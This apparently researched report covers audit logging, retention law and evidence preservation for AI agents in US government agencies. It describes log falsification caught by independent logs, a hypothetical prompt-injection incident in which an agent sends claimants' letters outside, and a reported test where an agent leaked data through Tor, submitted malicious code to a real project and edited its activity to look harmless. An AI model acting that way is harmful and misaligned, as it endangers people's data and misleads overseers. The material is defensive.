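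Some researchers propose publishing the roots on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single organisation controls. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated the cost per 100,000 events at $2.30 on a low-fee network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. They accept that a hash chain with write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that a blockchain is mainly useful when parties to a dispute have not agreed on a neutral record-keeper. Government agencies rarely have this problem, because they can arrange in advance for an inspector general or another department to hold the roots.

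How often the agency sends out roots matters more than who receives them. If the log gains one entry a second and the service sends a root every 100 entries, an intruder who takes over the recorder can rewrite up to 100 seconds of earlier entries undetected. The intruder can also write false entries from then on with valid hashes, signatures and timestamps.

### False and missing entries

All of these methods can reveal that someone altered an entry after it was written, but they cannot show that the entry was true or that the program recorded every event.

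*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) showed that a hash chain can miss falsification by the program that writes the log. The researchers tested a coding agent whose log is written by the same program that runs its model. They added a hash chain to the log, then made the program falsify the log during 28 runs. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed its check all 28 times because each false log had not changed since the program wrote it. A second log, kept outside the program, exposed all 28 falsifications.

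Reading a log carefully for signs of tampering is a poor substitute for keeping a second log. Dai and colleagues altered one detail in each of 115 records and asked AI models and people whether anyone had tampered with the records.

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
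| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but largely because it tended to flag everything as suspicious. The researchers had refined their alterations until they were hard to spot, so clumsier tampering would be easier to notice. Even so, an agency cannot rely on an investigator to notice that a line is missing from an orderly log.

The researchers also examined 16 software frameworks for building agents, and none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. An agency that builds on one of them would have to add a second log that outsiders can check this way.

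### Comparing independent logs

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives an invented example of how a second log helps. A firm says that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's log for March is signed and hash-chained, and it passes its checks. It contains three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, recorded four.

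The agent may have sent the fourth email without logging it, or the log may have lost the entry. A person may also have sent it from the account the agent used. The gateway's record cannot rule this out because it shows only the account. This would be much less likely if the agent had its own account.

Zhao argues that a claim about an agent can be checked only if it specifies which records would settle it and who writes them. For example, one unapproved email disproves a firm's claim that its agent sends no email without approval, as long as the approval log is complete. Proving the claim is much harder, because the firm needs an independent record that would have shown every email, including any the agent left out of its own log, and signatures on the agent's log cannot provide that.

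Government agencies already have many suitable records. The *Information security manual* lists databases, network gateways and identity providers (the systems that check who is logging in) among the sources of security logs. For the repair agents at the benefits portal, an investigator could make these comparisons.

| Claim in the agent's record | Independent record to compare |
|---|---|
| It changed no claimants' data | The database's own log of changes |
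| It sent nothing outside the agency | The network gateway's log of destinations and volumes |
| It created no new server or account | The cloud provider's log of administrative actions |
| It acted only after approval | The approval system's log |

The comparison should run in both directions. If the database recorded 41 deletions under the agent's account and the agent's log has 40, the log is missing one. If the agent's log has 41 and the database recorded 40, a deletion may have failed, or someone may have added a false entry. Matching entries is much easier if both logs contain the same request number. Independent logs also have gaps. For example, a gateway may show that two gigabytes of encrypted data left the network but not which documents the data included.

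In their largest fair test of this method, Dai and colleagues fixed the rules for comparing logs before collecting the records. The second log captured all traffic between the program and the model, and the processes started and files changed on the computer. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and did not wrongly report an invented or rewritten entry in any of the 84 unaltered records.

In a harder case, the program changed failed test results to passes before the model received them. The log of model traffic then contained the same false results as the program's own record. But the operating system had recorded that the test processes ended with errors, which exposed all 11 false results. An agency should therefore log what an agent does to its systems as well as what its model receives and produces.

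The experiments used coding tasks that lasted at most seven minutes, so government agents that run for hours across several systems will probably produce more discrepancies with innocent causes. The method also works only if the agent cannot bypass the second log. In the largest test, the researchers blocked every network route except the one through their recorder.

Two logs are independent only if no single party can change both. The joint guidance recommends several independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports against system logs, but an administrator who can edit both the database log and the agent's record can make them match. The agency should keep its logs under separate control, as it should its finder, approver and changer accounts.

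### Accidental loss

Logs also lose entries by accident. Jing found that when programs wrote to one log at the same time, 9.66% of records were lost with two writers and 31.32% with eight. File locking, which makes writers take turns, ended the loss but made writing take about 4.5 times as long. Simultaneous writing can also break a hash chain. If two programs both read the latest hash and each add an entry based on it, the chain splits in two and looks as though someone has tampered with it. A single recording service that writes all the entries avoids both problems.

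Some log entries are lost because of how the agent software is designed. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. Dai and colleagues found that when the model requested several at once, the program rejected the reply and recorded neither it nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, entries were missing from 19 of 28 runs, although nobody had tampered with the program and each log looked complete.

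Numbering the entries exposes many gaps. If the store receives entries 30 and 32, it can request 31 from the sender, as long as the sender keeps its copy until the store confirms receipt. Losing the last few entries leaves no gap in the numbers, so each server should also regularly send the number of its latest entry. Numbering cannot reveal events that were never logged, such as SWE-agent's rejected replies. The software that reads the log also needs checking. In Jing's system, it silently skipped damaged lines, so a search could miss an entry that was still in the file.

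The agency can estimate how often log entries are lost by having a test account perform known harmless actions and checking that each appears in the log. If all 100 test actions appear, the true loss rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. The tests should run at busy times, when several programs are writing at once.

A gap in a log does not prove wrongdoing. In another part of Zhao's example, the firm cannot find an approval for one email because it lost an hour of the approval log while moving data to new storage. The person may well have approved the email, so Zhao classes the question as undecidable and reports the lost log as a separate failure.

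The deployment service can write a log entry before it installs a package in production and another when it finishes. If the service crashes halfway, investigators can still see from the first entry that an installation may have begun. The service should not install anything until the log store confirms the first entry. A logging failure would then delay repairs, so the agency needs a second log store for urgent fixes.

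## How much to keep, for how long, and what the law requires

An agency can protect a log from every agent and administrator and still lawfully delete it before anyone needs it. One way to avoid this is to keep almost every log for a long fixed period, since nobody knows in advance which entries will matter. The alternative is to keep most logs for less time and concentrate spending on the systems whose compromise would do the most harm. US civilian agencies had to follow a fixed 30-month retention rule from August 2021 until May 2026, when the White House replaced it with a 12-month minimum and told them to set priorities by risk.

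### The 30-month rule

In December 2020 the security company FireEye discovered that attackers had hidden a back door in an update to SolarWinds' network software, which many agencies used. Customers had been installing the update since March, so investigators needed logs going back about nine months. The intruders had been inside SolarWinds' own network since at least September 2019.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management policy for federal agencies, responded with memorandum M-21-31. That memorandum, *Improving the Federal Government's Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents* (Young, 2021), sorted logs into four levels by how useful they were for detecting threats. Agencies then moved up through four tiers.

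| Tier | What the agency logs | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EL0, not effective | Not all of the most critical logs | None |
| EL1, basic | All of the most critical logs | August 2022 |
| EL2, intermediate | The next two levels as well | February 2023 |
| EL3, advanced | Everything on the list | August 2023 |

The levels determined when an agency had to start keeping a log, but had almost no effect on how long the agency had to keep it. Agencies had to keep nearly every category for 12 months in active storage, where staff can search it easily, and then for another 18 months in cheaper cold storage. The main exception was full packet capture, a copy of all the traffic crossing a network, which agencies had to keep for only 72 hours because it is so bulky.

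M-21-31 predates AI agents and does not mention them, but it required agencies at the top tier to monitor the behaviour of "all user and non-user accounts", which would include an agent's account. They also had to log privileged commands, file access and database queries. An agency that met these requirements would have a good record of which files an agent opened and what it changed, but not necessarily of the agent's instructions or the model's output.

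### The theft of government email in 2023

In 2023 hackers linked to China stole email from the State Department, the Commerce Department and other organisations. They had obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in, so Microsoft's servers treated them as the owners of the mailboxes. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel that investigated the theft, reported in 2024 that the attackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department.

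The State Department discovered the intrusion in June 2023 through an alert its security staff had written for unusual entries in MailItemsAccessed, a log that records each time someone opens a mailbox item. The department had this log because it paid for a more expensive Microsoft licence. Agencies with the cheaper licence could not see it. Microsoft announced later that year that it would give customers more of its logs at no extra charge, and CISA has since published a playbook on using them.

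Supporters of broad logging often cite this case. It strongly supports collecting more kinds of log, but it is weaker evidence for keeping them for 30 months, because the alert worked on entries that were hours or days old. The State Department would have caught the attackers just as quickly if it had deleted each log after six months.

Short log retention probably prevented Microsoft from explaining how the attackers took the key, although it did not prevent anyone from detecting the theft. In September 2023, Microsoft said it had no logs showing how the key was taken because of its retention policies. It could offer only a probable explanation, and it later withdrew parts of it.

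### How far agencies complied

In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reported that 20 of 23 agencies had missed the August deadline for the top tier. Of those, 17 were still at EL0. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) lists the three reasons the agencies gave: too few staff, technical difficulties with logging, and limits on sharing threat information.

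The result was poor, but the tiers make it look worse than it was. A department stayed at EL0 if one component failed to keep one type of critical log in the required format for the required time, so a department that logged 95% of its systems well would have had the same rating as one that logged nothing. GAO's figures show that agencies could not meet the rule on time, but give little indication of how many investigations failed for lack of logs.

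GovCIO Media's *OMB Shifts Federal Cyber Logging Rules to Risk-Based Security* reports that many federal security leaders considered the 2021 rule costly and hard to implement. Supporters of fixed retention could reply that Congress and OMB should have paid for the storage and staff. A rule that most agencies fail to meet also creates a problem for investigators, who cannot rely on any particular log being there.

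### The 12-month minimum

On 22 May 2026 OMB rescinded M-21-31 with immediate effect and replaced it with M-26-14. OMB's director, Russell Vought, wrote in *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026) that the old memorandum had improved agencies' basic capabilities, but that some of its requirements, such as keeping vast amounts of data with no clear use, had proved "neither operationally feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies".

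| | M-21-31 (2021) | M-26-14 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Searchable at once | 12 months | 6 months |
| Total retention | 30 months | 12 months |
| What to log | A detailed list of log types | Whatever supports 11 activities, such as identifying who acted and what they changed or destroyed |
| How OMB measures progress | One tier for the whole agency | The share of systems at each maturity level |
| Regular hash checks on logs | Required at the first tier | Required at the third of four levels |

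Agencies now have to log both for continuous monitoring, which means noticing suspicious activity as it happens, and for investigation after a suspected compromise. Six months of searchable logs are meant to support monitoring. Investigators can retrieve older logs from cheaper storage until the logs are a year old. The memorandum does not apply to national security systems or to certain military and intelligence systems.

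The change in the last row of the table matters for agents, though it has attracted less attention than the shorter retention period. Under the 2021 rule, even the basic tier required agencies to protect logs cryptographically and check them against their hashes throughout the retention period. Under the new rule, an agency at the first level only has to store its logs. The fourth level requires two approvals before anyone retires a log, but no agency has a deadline for reaching that level.

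CyberScoop reported that at least one analyst feared the change would do harm. John Harmon, a vice president at Elastic, which sells software for searching logs, defended it as "a pragmatic update" and urged agencies to prioritize trusted, searchable data over volume. Elastic gains if agencies spend less on storage and more on search, but his argument is sound up to a point, because a log that analysts can't find during an incident is not much more useful than a deleted one.

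### CISA's instructions on agents

Vought's memorandum mentions AI as a tool for attackers and for analysing logs, but does not name AI agents as something to log. The 11 activities still cover much of what an agent does, because the agency must be able to identify the account behind each operation and the data that account accessed, changed or destroyed.

CISA filled part of the gap on 20 August, when it published the Logging Reference Architecture, the detailed guidance that M-26-14 had called for. Sean Barmettler (2026) writes in *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started* that CISA wants agencies to log user prompts, system prompts, model outputs, agents' decisions and actions, and the model's lineage. The logs should give investigators enough context to tell normal behaviour from a manipulated prompt. Barmettler works for Swish, a contractor that sells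 logging services to agencies.

That list includes most of the fields an investigator needs to reconstruct an agent's action. Barmettler's version leaves out the delegation chain and the inputs an agent retrieves, such as a web page with a planted instruction, although the requirement for context might cover the inputs.

CISA also set rules for agencies that use AI to analyse logs. Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* reports that CISA treats an AI tool's output as derived data, not as an authoritative record of an event. If a model writes a timeline of the portal incident, the agency must keep the original log entries and a link to them from each line of the timeline.

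The architecture's publication triggered deadlines for agencies. Their logging plans were due on 18 November, as Jane Edwards (2026) reported in *CISA Issues Logging Reference Architecture*. Agencies must reach the first maturity level by 18 December, the second by 16 February 2027 and the third by 6 July 2027.

Barmettler points out that an agency could reach the third of these levels on time and still violate the minimum baseline that applies to every agency. The baseline includes six months of searchable logs, but the third level requires only three months, and the six-month requirement appears only at the fourth. Default settings may cause the same problem. In *Enable Diagnostic Logging for AI Services and Agents*, Microsoft suggests keeping agents' logs searchable for 90 to 180 days, and 90 days is about half the federal minimum.

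### When a fault comes to light

Whether 12 months is enough depends on how long agents' mistakes stay hidden. A crash of the benefits portal is obvious within minutes, but a small hole in its access check may stay hidden for months.

Suppose there is a fixed chance q each month that somebody discovers a fault. The chance that the fault is still hidden after R months, when the agency deletes the record of the change that caused it, is

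(1 − q)ᴿ.

| Chance of discovery each month | Record gone under a 12-month rule | Record gone under a 30-month rule |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1% | Almost never |
| 10% | 28% | 4% |
| 5% | 54% | 21% |

The discovery rates are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. The 18 extra months add very little for obvious faults, but for hard-to-notice ones, a 12-month rule loses the record of the change in a large share of cases. The Windows defect behind Microsoft's email outage in November 2026 had been running for over three months before anyone noticed it, even though nobody was trying to hide it.

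A risk-based policy can allow for this, since both of OMB's periods are minimums. The agency could keep the record of every change an agent makes in production for several years, and after 12 months delete the logs of routine scans that changed nothing. An agency may not adopt such a policy, because the people who pay for storage notice its cost every month, while the benefit appears only after a rare incident.

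### What storage costs

OMB gave cost as a reason for shortening retention, and agent traces can need a lot of storage. Suppose an agency's agents complete 2,000 runs a day, each with 200 model calls. As calculated earlier, a log that stores every request in full needs about 100 megabytes per run, although only 1 megabyte of that is unique text and the rest is repetition. Over a 30-day month, the full logs would take up about 6,000 gigabytes.

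Assume that searchable storage costs $0.10 per gigabyte per month and cold storage $0.01. Under the old rule, the agency always holds 12 months of searchable logs and 18 months of cold ones, so its monthly bill is

6,000 × (12 × $0.10 + 18 × $0.01) = $8,280.

Under the new rule, it holds six months of each:

6,000 × (6 × $0.10 + 6 × $0.01) = $3,960.

| How the agency stores the text | Monthly bill, 30-month rule | Monthly bill, 12-month rule |
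|---|---|---|
| Every request in full | $8,280 | $3,960 |
| Each piece of text once | $83 | $40 |

The shorter rule roughly halves the bill, while storing each piece of text once cuts it by 99%, so an agency that does this for 30 months pays far less than one that keeps every duplicate for 12. These figures use assumed prices and leave out staff and the fee that many suppliers charge for loading data into a search platform, which can exceed the cost of storage. Ordinary network logs contain much less repetition, so OMB's complaint about cost is more convincing for them.

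Traces of production changes cost even less to store because there are fewer of them. An agency whose agents make 400 fixes a week would produce about 21 gigabytes of traces a year. Keeping six years of them in cold storage would cost about $1.25 a month at these prices, so cost is a poor reason to delete them early.

### When an agent's log becomes a federal record

OMB's retention periods are meant for security. The Federal Records Act, overseen by the National Archives and Records Administration (NARA), separately governs what agencies must preserve as evidence of what they did. On 21 August 2026, a day after CISA published its architecture, NARA issued guidance on how the Act applies to AI.

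NARA's *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* states that using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. Recorded information becomes a record only if an agency makes or receives it in the course of public business and preserves it, or should preserve it, for its value as evidence or information. Relevant factors include whether the agency relied on the information in a decision, circulated it, built it into its systems or has a legal duty to keep it.

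In one NARA scenario, an employee asks an AI platform questions for a white paper, then changes topic and never uses the answers. Those questions and answers are probably not records, even though the employee switched on a feature that saved them. In another, an agency logs everything its employees do on its AI platform. The security department suspects one employee of misuse, copies that person's log and uses it to investigate. The copied log is then a federal record, although keeping a log inside the AI system does not by itself make the log a record.

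This guidance is sensible for chatbots. FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* reported it as a relaxation. Without it, an agency of 10,000 people who each wrote 20 prompts a working day would have to manage about 50 million prompts a year, almost none of them useful to a historian or an inspector general.

It is much harder to apply to an agent that repairs systems. NARA lists five common uses of AI: answering research questions, summarising documents, drafting them, revising them, and transcribing or summarising meetings. Each produces text that a person then uses or ignores, depending on whether they decide it matters. When an agent changes the benefits portal, there is no such step, because the change takes effect as soon as the deployment service installs it.

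The biggest problem is that an agency may delete an agent's trace before anyone knows it is needed. Suppose an agent's fix goes live in January, the agency deletes the trace in March, and in June a claimant finds that the fix exposed other people's documents. If a trace becomes a record only when somebody captures it for an investigation, the agency broke no records law by deleting it, and investigators have no trace to capture in June.

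Read closely, the guidance gives more protection than this. NARA advises agencies to treat material as a record if they determine that they need it for legal or business purposes, even if no existing policy covers it. M-26-14 already requires agencies to keep logs that identify who changed what. NARA also expects agencies' policies to document "the taking of necessary actions" and to protect the rights of people affected by the government's actions. A trace that shows why strangers could read a claimant's documents serves both purposes.

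Agencies would be wise to treat logs of an agent's changes to production systems as records when the agent creates them, because these logs document official acts from the start. The guidance permits this because each agency has the main responsibility for deciding what counts as a record. NARA's statement that keeping an audit trail does not make it a record concerns logs of employees' activity, most of which never leads to any official act.

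The company blog post *NARA's AI Records Guidance (AC 11.2026)*, by Qflow, accepts that agencies need not capture every prompt but warns that this is "not the good news it appears to be". The warning is fair for agencies that use AI agents, because they must decide what to keep, often before they know what will go wrong.

Where the trace is stored can also affect whether records law applies. According to NARA, an agency has not necessarily received information that an outside AI platform merely retains. So if a supplier hosts the repair agent and keeps its traces, records law may not cover them until the agency downloads them, and the supplier may delete them on its own schedule. OMB's logging rule, however, covers systems that contractors run for an agency. The contract should require the supplier to send each trace to the agency's log store as the agent works.

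### Which disposal schedule applies

Once a log is a federal record, the agency may destroy it only under a records schedule that NARA has approved. NARA publishes general schedules for common types of record, and several could plausibly cover an agent's trace.

| Type of record | When the agency may destroy it |
|---|---|
| Transitory record, needed for less than 180 days | When no longer needed |
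| Intermediary record, used to create a later one | When the later record exists |
| Access logs and audit trails of ordinary systems | When business use ends |
| The same for highly sensitive, vulnerable systems | Six years after the account closes or its password changes |
| Cybersecurity event logs | At 30 months |
| Records of a security incident | Three years after follow-up work ends |

The same trace could last less than a day or more than six years, depending on which row an official picks. The second row is the most dangerous because an agency could technically argue that the agent's trace was only a step towards the finished fix, and destroy it as soon as the new code existed. That would remove most of the evidence of how the fix came about.

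Under NARA's guidance, when someone uses AI to write an email, the schedule for emails applies, and the use of AI is secondary. By the same reasoning, when an agent changes a production system, the agency should apply the schedule for system changes. Under NARA's general schedule for IT, agencies keep configuration and change management records for five years after the system is replaced. Agencies would then keep the trace, the approval and the release record for the same period, which makes sense because an investigator needs all three.

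The six-year period starts when an account closes or its password changes, so how long an agency must keep an agent's trace depends on how it manages the agent's accounts. If the agency keeps an account open with the same key for four years after a trace is made, it would have to keep that trace for ten years. If it gives the agent a new identity for each task, the limit would simply be six years.

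The 30-month row raises a legal problem that OMB has not resolved. NARA wrote the row to match M-21-31. In *General Records Schedule 3.2* (2023), NARA tells agencies to destroy "Logs required by OMB Memo M-21-31" at 30 months, or later if they have a business use for them. The row was one of the first changes to that part of the schedule since 2014, according to Nextgov's *NARA to Publish First Update to Cybersecurity Records Rules Since 2014* (2023).

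OMB has now rescinded M-21-31, the memorandum that the schedule cites. Vought's replacement memorandum states that the 12-month minimum does not relieve agencies of their duties under records schedules. In *Frequently Asked Questions about GRS 3.2, Information Systems Security Records* (2024), NARA says that an OMB memorandum gives no legal authority to dispose of records. On 4 December 2026, that page still cited M-21-31 when describing the 30-month period.

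An agency that wants to delete event logs after 12 months therefore has three possible arguments. It can argue that the 30-month item still applies, but then it must wait another 18 months. It can argue that the item lapsed with M-21-31, but then the logs have no schedule from this source, and the agency may not destroy them until it finds or obtains another. Or it can argue that the logs are not federal records, which is plausible for logs of routine network traffic but much less plausible for logs of an agent's changes to a live system.

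An agency that wants to keep logs for only 12 months could ask NARA to approve its own schedule. NARA told agencies to do this in a similar case, when they wanted to use the 24-month period that M-21-31 allowed for one type of cloud log. Until an agency has that approval, much of the saving that OMB promised may not be lawfully available to it.

### Personal and classified data in traces

Long retention is a security risk as well as a storage expense. If an agent opens a claimant's medical letter while investigating a fault, the letter's text enters the agent's trace, along with any password or key the agent read. The trace then holds a second copy of sensitive data, often with weaker access rules than the original. An intruder who breaks into the log store gets the contents of every document agents have read.

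NARA states that its guidance sets no policy on privacy or security. M-26-14 required CISA to include guidance on preventing logs from capturing or exposing data unlawfully. Barmettler reports that CISA's architecture has agencies apply redaction and sharing limits at a controlled point in the pipeline. After a suspected compromise, agencies must give logs to CISA and the FBI on request, within legal limits.

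The Privacy Act of 1974 also lets agencies keep only personal information that is relevant and necessary to their purposes, and it requires a public notice for any system from which staff retrieve records by a person's name or number. A trace store that staff routinely search by claimant number could become such a system without anyone intending it. People can also request agency records under the Freedom of Information Act. Edwards (2025) reported in *Army CIO Issues Guidance on AI Compliance With Records Management, FOIA* that the US Army had told its staff that AI products must comply with that Act and with privacy and records rules.

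The simplest protection is to keep personal data away from the agent. The finder in the portal example reads source code and cannot access claimants' documents, so its traces are fairly safe to keep. If an agent must work with real data, the agency can store the sensitive text separately, encrypt each piece with its own key, and put only the hash in the main log. When the retention period for the personal data ends, the agency destroys the key. The log still shows that the agent read a document at 14:05 and what it did afterwards, and its hash chain still passes every check.

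A plain hash cannot reliably hide short pieces of data. There are only a billion possible nine-digit claimant numbers, and a modern graphics card can hash all of them in about a second, then look for a match. The agency should add a long random value to each piece of text before hashing it, and destroy that value when it destroys the key.

Separate encryption also makes write-once storage safer for personal data. Without encryption, a letter that enters a write-once log by mistake stays readable until the lock expires. Destroying the key to an encrypted letter makes it unreadable and leaves the log unchanged. But investigators lose the text too, so somebody has to check for open inquiries before destroying any key.

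Classified material needs stricter handling. If an agent copies a classified sentence into its prompt, the trace is classified, and so may be every backup and search index that receives it. An agency usually has to isolate and clean any unclassified system the material reaches, and logs that are forwarded immediately spread it within seconds. The agency should therefore run agents that can read classified data, and store their logs, only on systems cleared for that data.

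### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets log retention by what the AI system is for, whereas US rules set it mainly by the type of log. High-risk systems, a legal category that includes AI used to decide who gets public benefits, must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor how the system operates. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must each keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

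In 2026 the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone these duties. For systems in listed areas such as benefits and policing, the starting date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Systems that public authorities already use can have longer, in most cases until August 2030.

An agent that repairs a government website would often fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk category because it does not decide who receives benefits. AI that serves as a safety component of critical infrastructure is high-risk, but the Act's recitals exclude components used solely for cybersecurity. The Act could therefore require a European benefits office to log the AI that assesses claims but not the agent that rewrites the access check protecting those claims. The office's general security and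 data protection duties would still apply, and the General Data Protection Regulation requires it to be able to show that it protects personal data.

Where the Act does apply, its six-month minimum is half the American one. If faults have a 10% chance of being discovered each month, as assumed earlier, about 53% would still be hidden when a six-month log expired. European agencies may keep logs longer, but they have to justify the extra time if the logs contain personal data. Separating personal data from the record of an agent's actions is therefore even more useful there than in the United States.

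## Preserving evidence before repair and investigating an agent's actions

Retention rules protect the logs an agency has collected. But when staff discover an incident, much of the evidence is not in any log, and ordinary repair work can destroy it. Restarting a server clears its memory, and rebuilding it from a clean copy also removes its temporary files. A patch overwrites the flawed file and may change the dates on many others.

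Engineers have good reasons to make repairs quickly, especially if claimants' documents are leaking. Preserving evidence usually delays repairs less than it might seem, because staff can stop an agent without deleting it, and the evidence that disappears first is often quick to copy.

### What disappears first

The standard advice is to collect evidence in order of volatility, starting with whatever will vanish soonest. *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (Dominique Brezinski and Tom Killalea, RFC 3227, Internet Engineering Task Force, 2002) gives this order: the processor's registers and cache; memory and the lists of running programs and network connections; temporary files; the disk; logs held on other machines; the physical layout of the network; and backups. It also advises investigators to finish collecting evidence before they shut a machine down or begin analysis, and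 not to trust the programs on the machine.

NIST's forensic guide, SP 800-86 (2006), recommends collecting data on network connections and login sessions first, presumably because these can change while memory is being copied. NIST's current incident guide, the third revision of SP 800-61 (2025), does not specify an order. It recommends that organisations collect data about an incident, preserve the data's integrity and provenance, and record what investigators do.

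Both the RFC and the forensic guide predate AI agents. An agent often runs in a container, an isolated space with its own files that the system may delete when the task ends. The same principle applied to an agent gives roughly this order.

| Evidence | How an agency loses it | What to save |
|---|---|---|
| The context, meaning the text the model would receive at its next step | The surrounding program stops, or replaces old text with a summary | The program's memory while it is paused |
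| The model server's cache | The supplier clears it, sometimes within minutes | Its identifier and the supplier's records, since the agency can rarely copy the cache |
| The temporary container | The system deletes it when the task ends | Its memory and files |
| Credentials | They expire, or staff delete the account | Their identifiers, permissions, and issue and expiry times |
| The memory store, where the agent keeps notes between runs | This agent or another overwrites a note | A dated copy, with any earlier versions |
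| The agent trace | Automatic deletion | The full trace and the stored inputs it refers to |
| The model itself | The supplier retires that version | The version number, the system prompt and a promise of continued access |

Agents that share a memory store or a task with the suspect agent also need to stop running, because they can overwrite the notes needed to explain what it did.

### Containing an agent in 73 minutes

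Suppose an agent that clears temporary files from the benefits portal follows an instruction planted in an uploaded document and starts sending claimants' letters to an outside address. The agency has rehearsed for this and responds as follows.

| Time | Action |
|---|---|
| 10:02 | The network gateway reports an unusual transfer from the agent's container |
| 10:04 | The on-call engineer blocks the container's outside connections and freezes it |
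| 10:06 | The engineer saves a list of the agent's credentials, revokes them, and freezes two other agents it had started |
| 10:10 | A records officer suspends automatic deletion of the relevant logs and asks the model's supplier to preserve its own |
| 10:12 | An investigator copies the container's memory and the server's list of connections |
| 10:20 | The investigator copies the memory store and the container's files, and takes a snapshot of the server's disk |
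| 10:35 | The investigator hashes each copy and records the time, the tool and both people present |
| 10:45 | The copies go to an evidence store that the agent's operators cannot change, and the recipient recalculates the hashes |
| 11:10 | A second investigator confirms that the copies open, and releases the system for repair |
| 11:15 | Engineers remove the planted text, narrow the agent's permissions and rebuild the container with new credentials |

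The leak ends two minutes after the alert, so waiting another 71 minutes to start the repair exposes no more letters. Freezing a container pauses its programs but keeps them in memory, whereas stopping it normally would erase the context.

The engineer freezes the agent before revoking its credentials because a running agent whose password fails may look for another one. Brezinski and Killalea similarly warn that an ordinary intruder's programs may wipe evidence when they lose their network connection. Ideally, one prepared command would block the container's network access and freeze it at the same time. The engineer still has to revoke the credentials because another program may have copied them. The saved memory probably contains them too, so they should stop working before anyone sends that file elsewhere. Some services accept a revoked token until it expires, so the engineer also has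 to check that each service refuses it.

Copying 64 gigabytes of memory at half a gigabyte per second takes about two minutes. Copying a two-terabyte disk at 0.2 gigabytes per second takes nearly three hours, but cloud providers can take a snapshot of the disk and finish the copy in the background. Collecting evidence therefore seldom needs to delay a repair for hours, and the main exception is old machines outside the cloud.

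### When stopping the harm destroys evidence

If a system cannot freeze a program, the engineer may have to choose between copying the program's memory and switching the machine off. If the agent is sending out 40 letters a minute, 80 more will go out during a two-minute copy. The engineer should switch the machine off, then write down what evidence was lost and why switching off was necessary. The same applies if the agent is deleting records or logs, if the fault endangers somebody's safety, or if nobody can tell whether the harm has stopped.

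If a faulty fix comes to light months later and outsiders can no longer exploit the flaw, delaying the repair by a few more hours will do little harm. Investigators can therefore collect all the evidence before engineers touch the system.

When an agency authorises containment in advance, as CISA recommends, the authorisation should also name the evidence to save. Otherwise an engineer will probably restart the server, since that is the usual remedy.

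### What Directive 26-04 requires

Directive 26-04, which sets patching deadlines for civilian agencies, requires an agency to examine a system for signs of an intrusion where its table of deadlines calls for "forensic triage". CISA summarises the duty as checking "whether an adversary compromised the asset before the patch was applied". The word "before" refers to the compromise and doesn't set a time for the check, so an agency could apparently patch first and check afterwards. By then, a restart may have erased the system's memory.

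CISA's implementation guidance recommends but does not require preserving evidence before repair. Inside Privacy describes a schedule that starts when CISA adds a flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities.

| Hours after listing | Recommended step |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | Decide whether the flaw needs triage, and set up communications that avoid possibly compromised systems |
| 2–24 | Save memory and other volatile data, collect the remaining evidence, then patch |
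| 6–24 | Contain affected systems without destroying evidence or alerting the intruder |
| 24–48 | Look for unauthorised access, movement between systems and stolen data |
| 48–72 | Report the timeline, findings and next steps |

Containment starts later here than at the benefits agency because the response begins with news of a flaw, before anyone knows whether an intruder is present. If the first search finds letters leaving the network, the agency should stop the leak at once.

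The advisory firm IANS notes that the directive is vague about what counts as forensic triage. In *Prep for CISA's New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026), IANS expects it to mean searching logs and other monitoring data for known signs of attack. That would involve much less than copying memory, though the directive links to NIST's SP 800-86, which covers volatile data such as memory.

IANS also points out that agencies need to do this only for flaws in the catalogue. The catalogue would almost never include a flaw in the portal's own code, and an agency's own agent can delete records without exploiting any flaw. The directive therefore gives agencies no general duty to save evidence before repairing what an agent has done.

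An agency can add that duty to its deployment controls. The policy gate could block a patch for any flaw that requires triage until the evidence store confirms that it holds a snapshot of the affected machine. A patching agent could not then skip the snapshot to meet a deadline.

### The UK AI Security Institute's incident of July 2026

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, investigated one of its own tests. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models attempted a security challenge on two simulated networks in a total of 122 runs. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the suppliers' misuse filters.

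On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had stopped all related runs and isolated the machines. Ending a run normally erases the contents of its memory, but the investigators still had transcripts of the agents' actions. They searched all 122 runs with automated scans, and experts also read them.

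They had several kinds of record, and each had gaps.

| Record | What it could show | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's network monitoring | That data left, when and by what route | The agent's purpose |
| Transcripts of the runs | The agent's actions and written reasoning, step by step | How outsiders responded, except where the agent saw it |
| The project's pages on GitHub, which hosts its code | What the agent submitted and what people replied | Anything the agent had since changed |

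When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The edits could have misled an investigator who relied only on the public pages. AISI later worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind. Removing it protects other users, but an agency in the same position should first save a copy and, if possible, the hosting company's record of edits.

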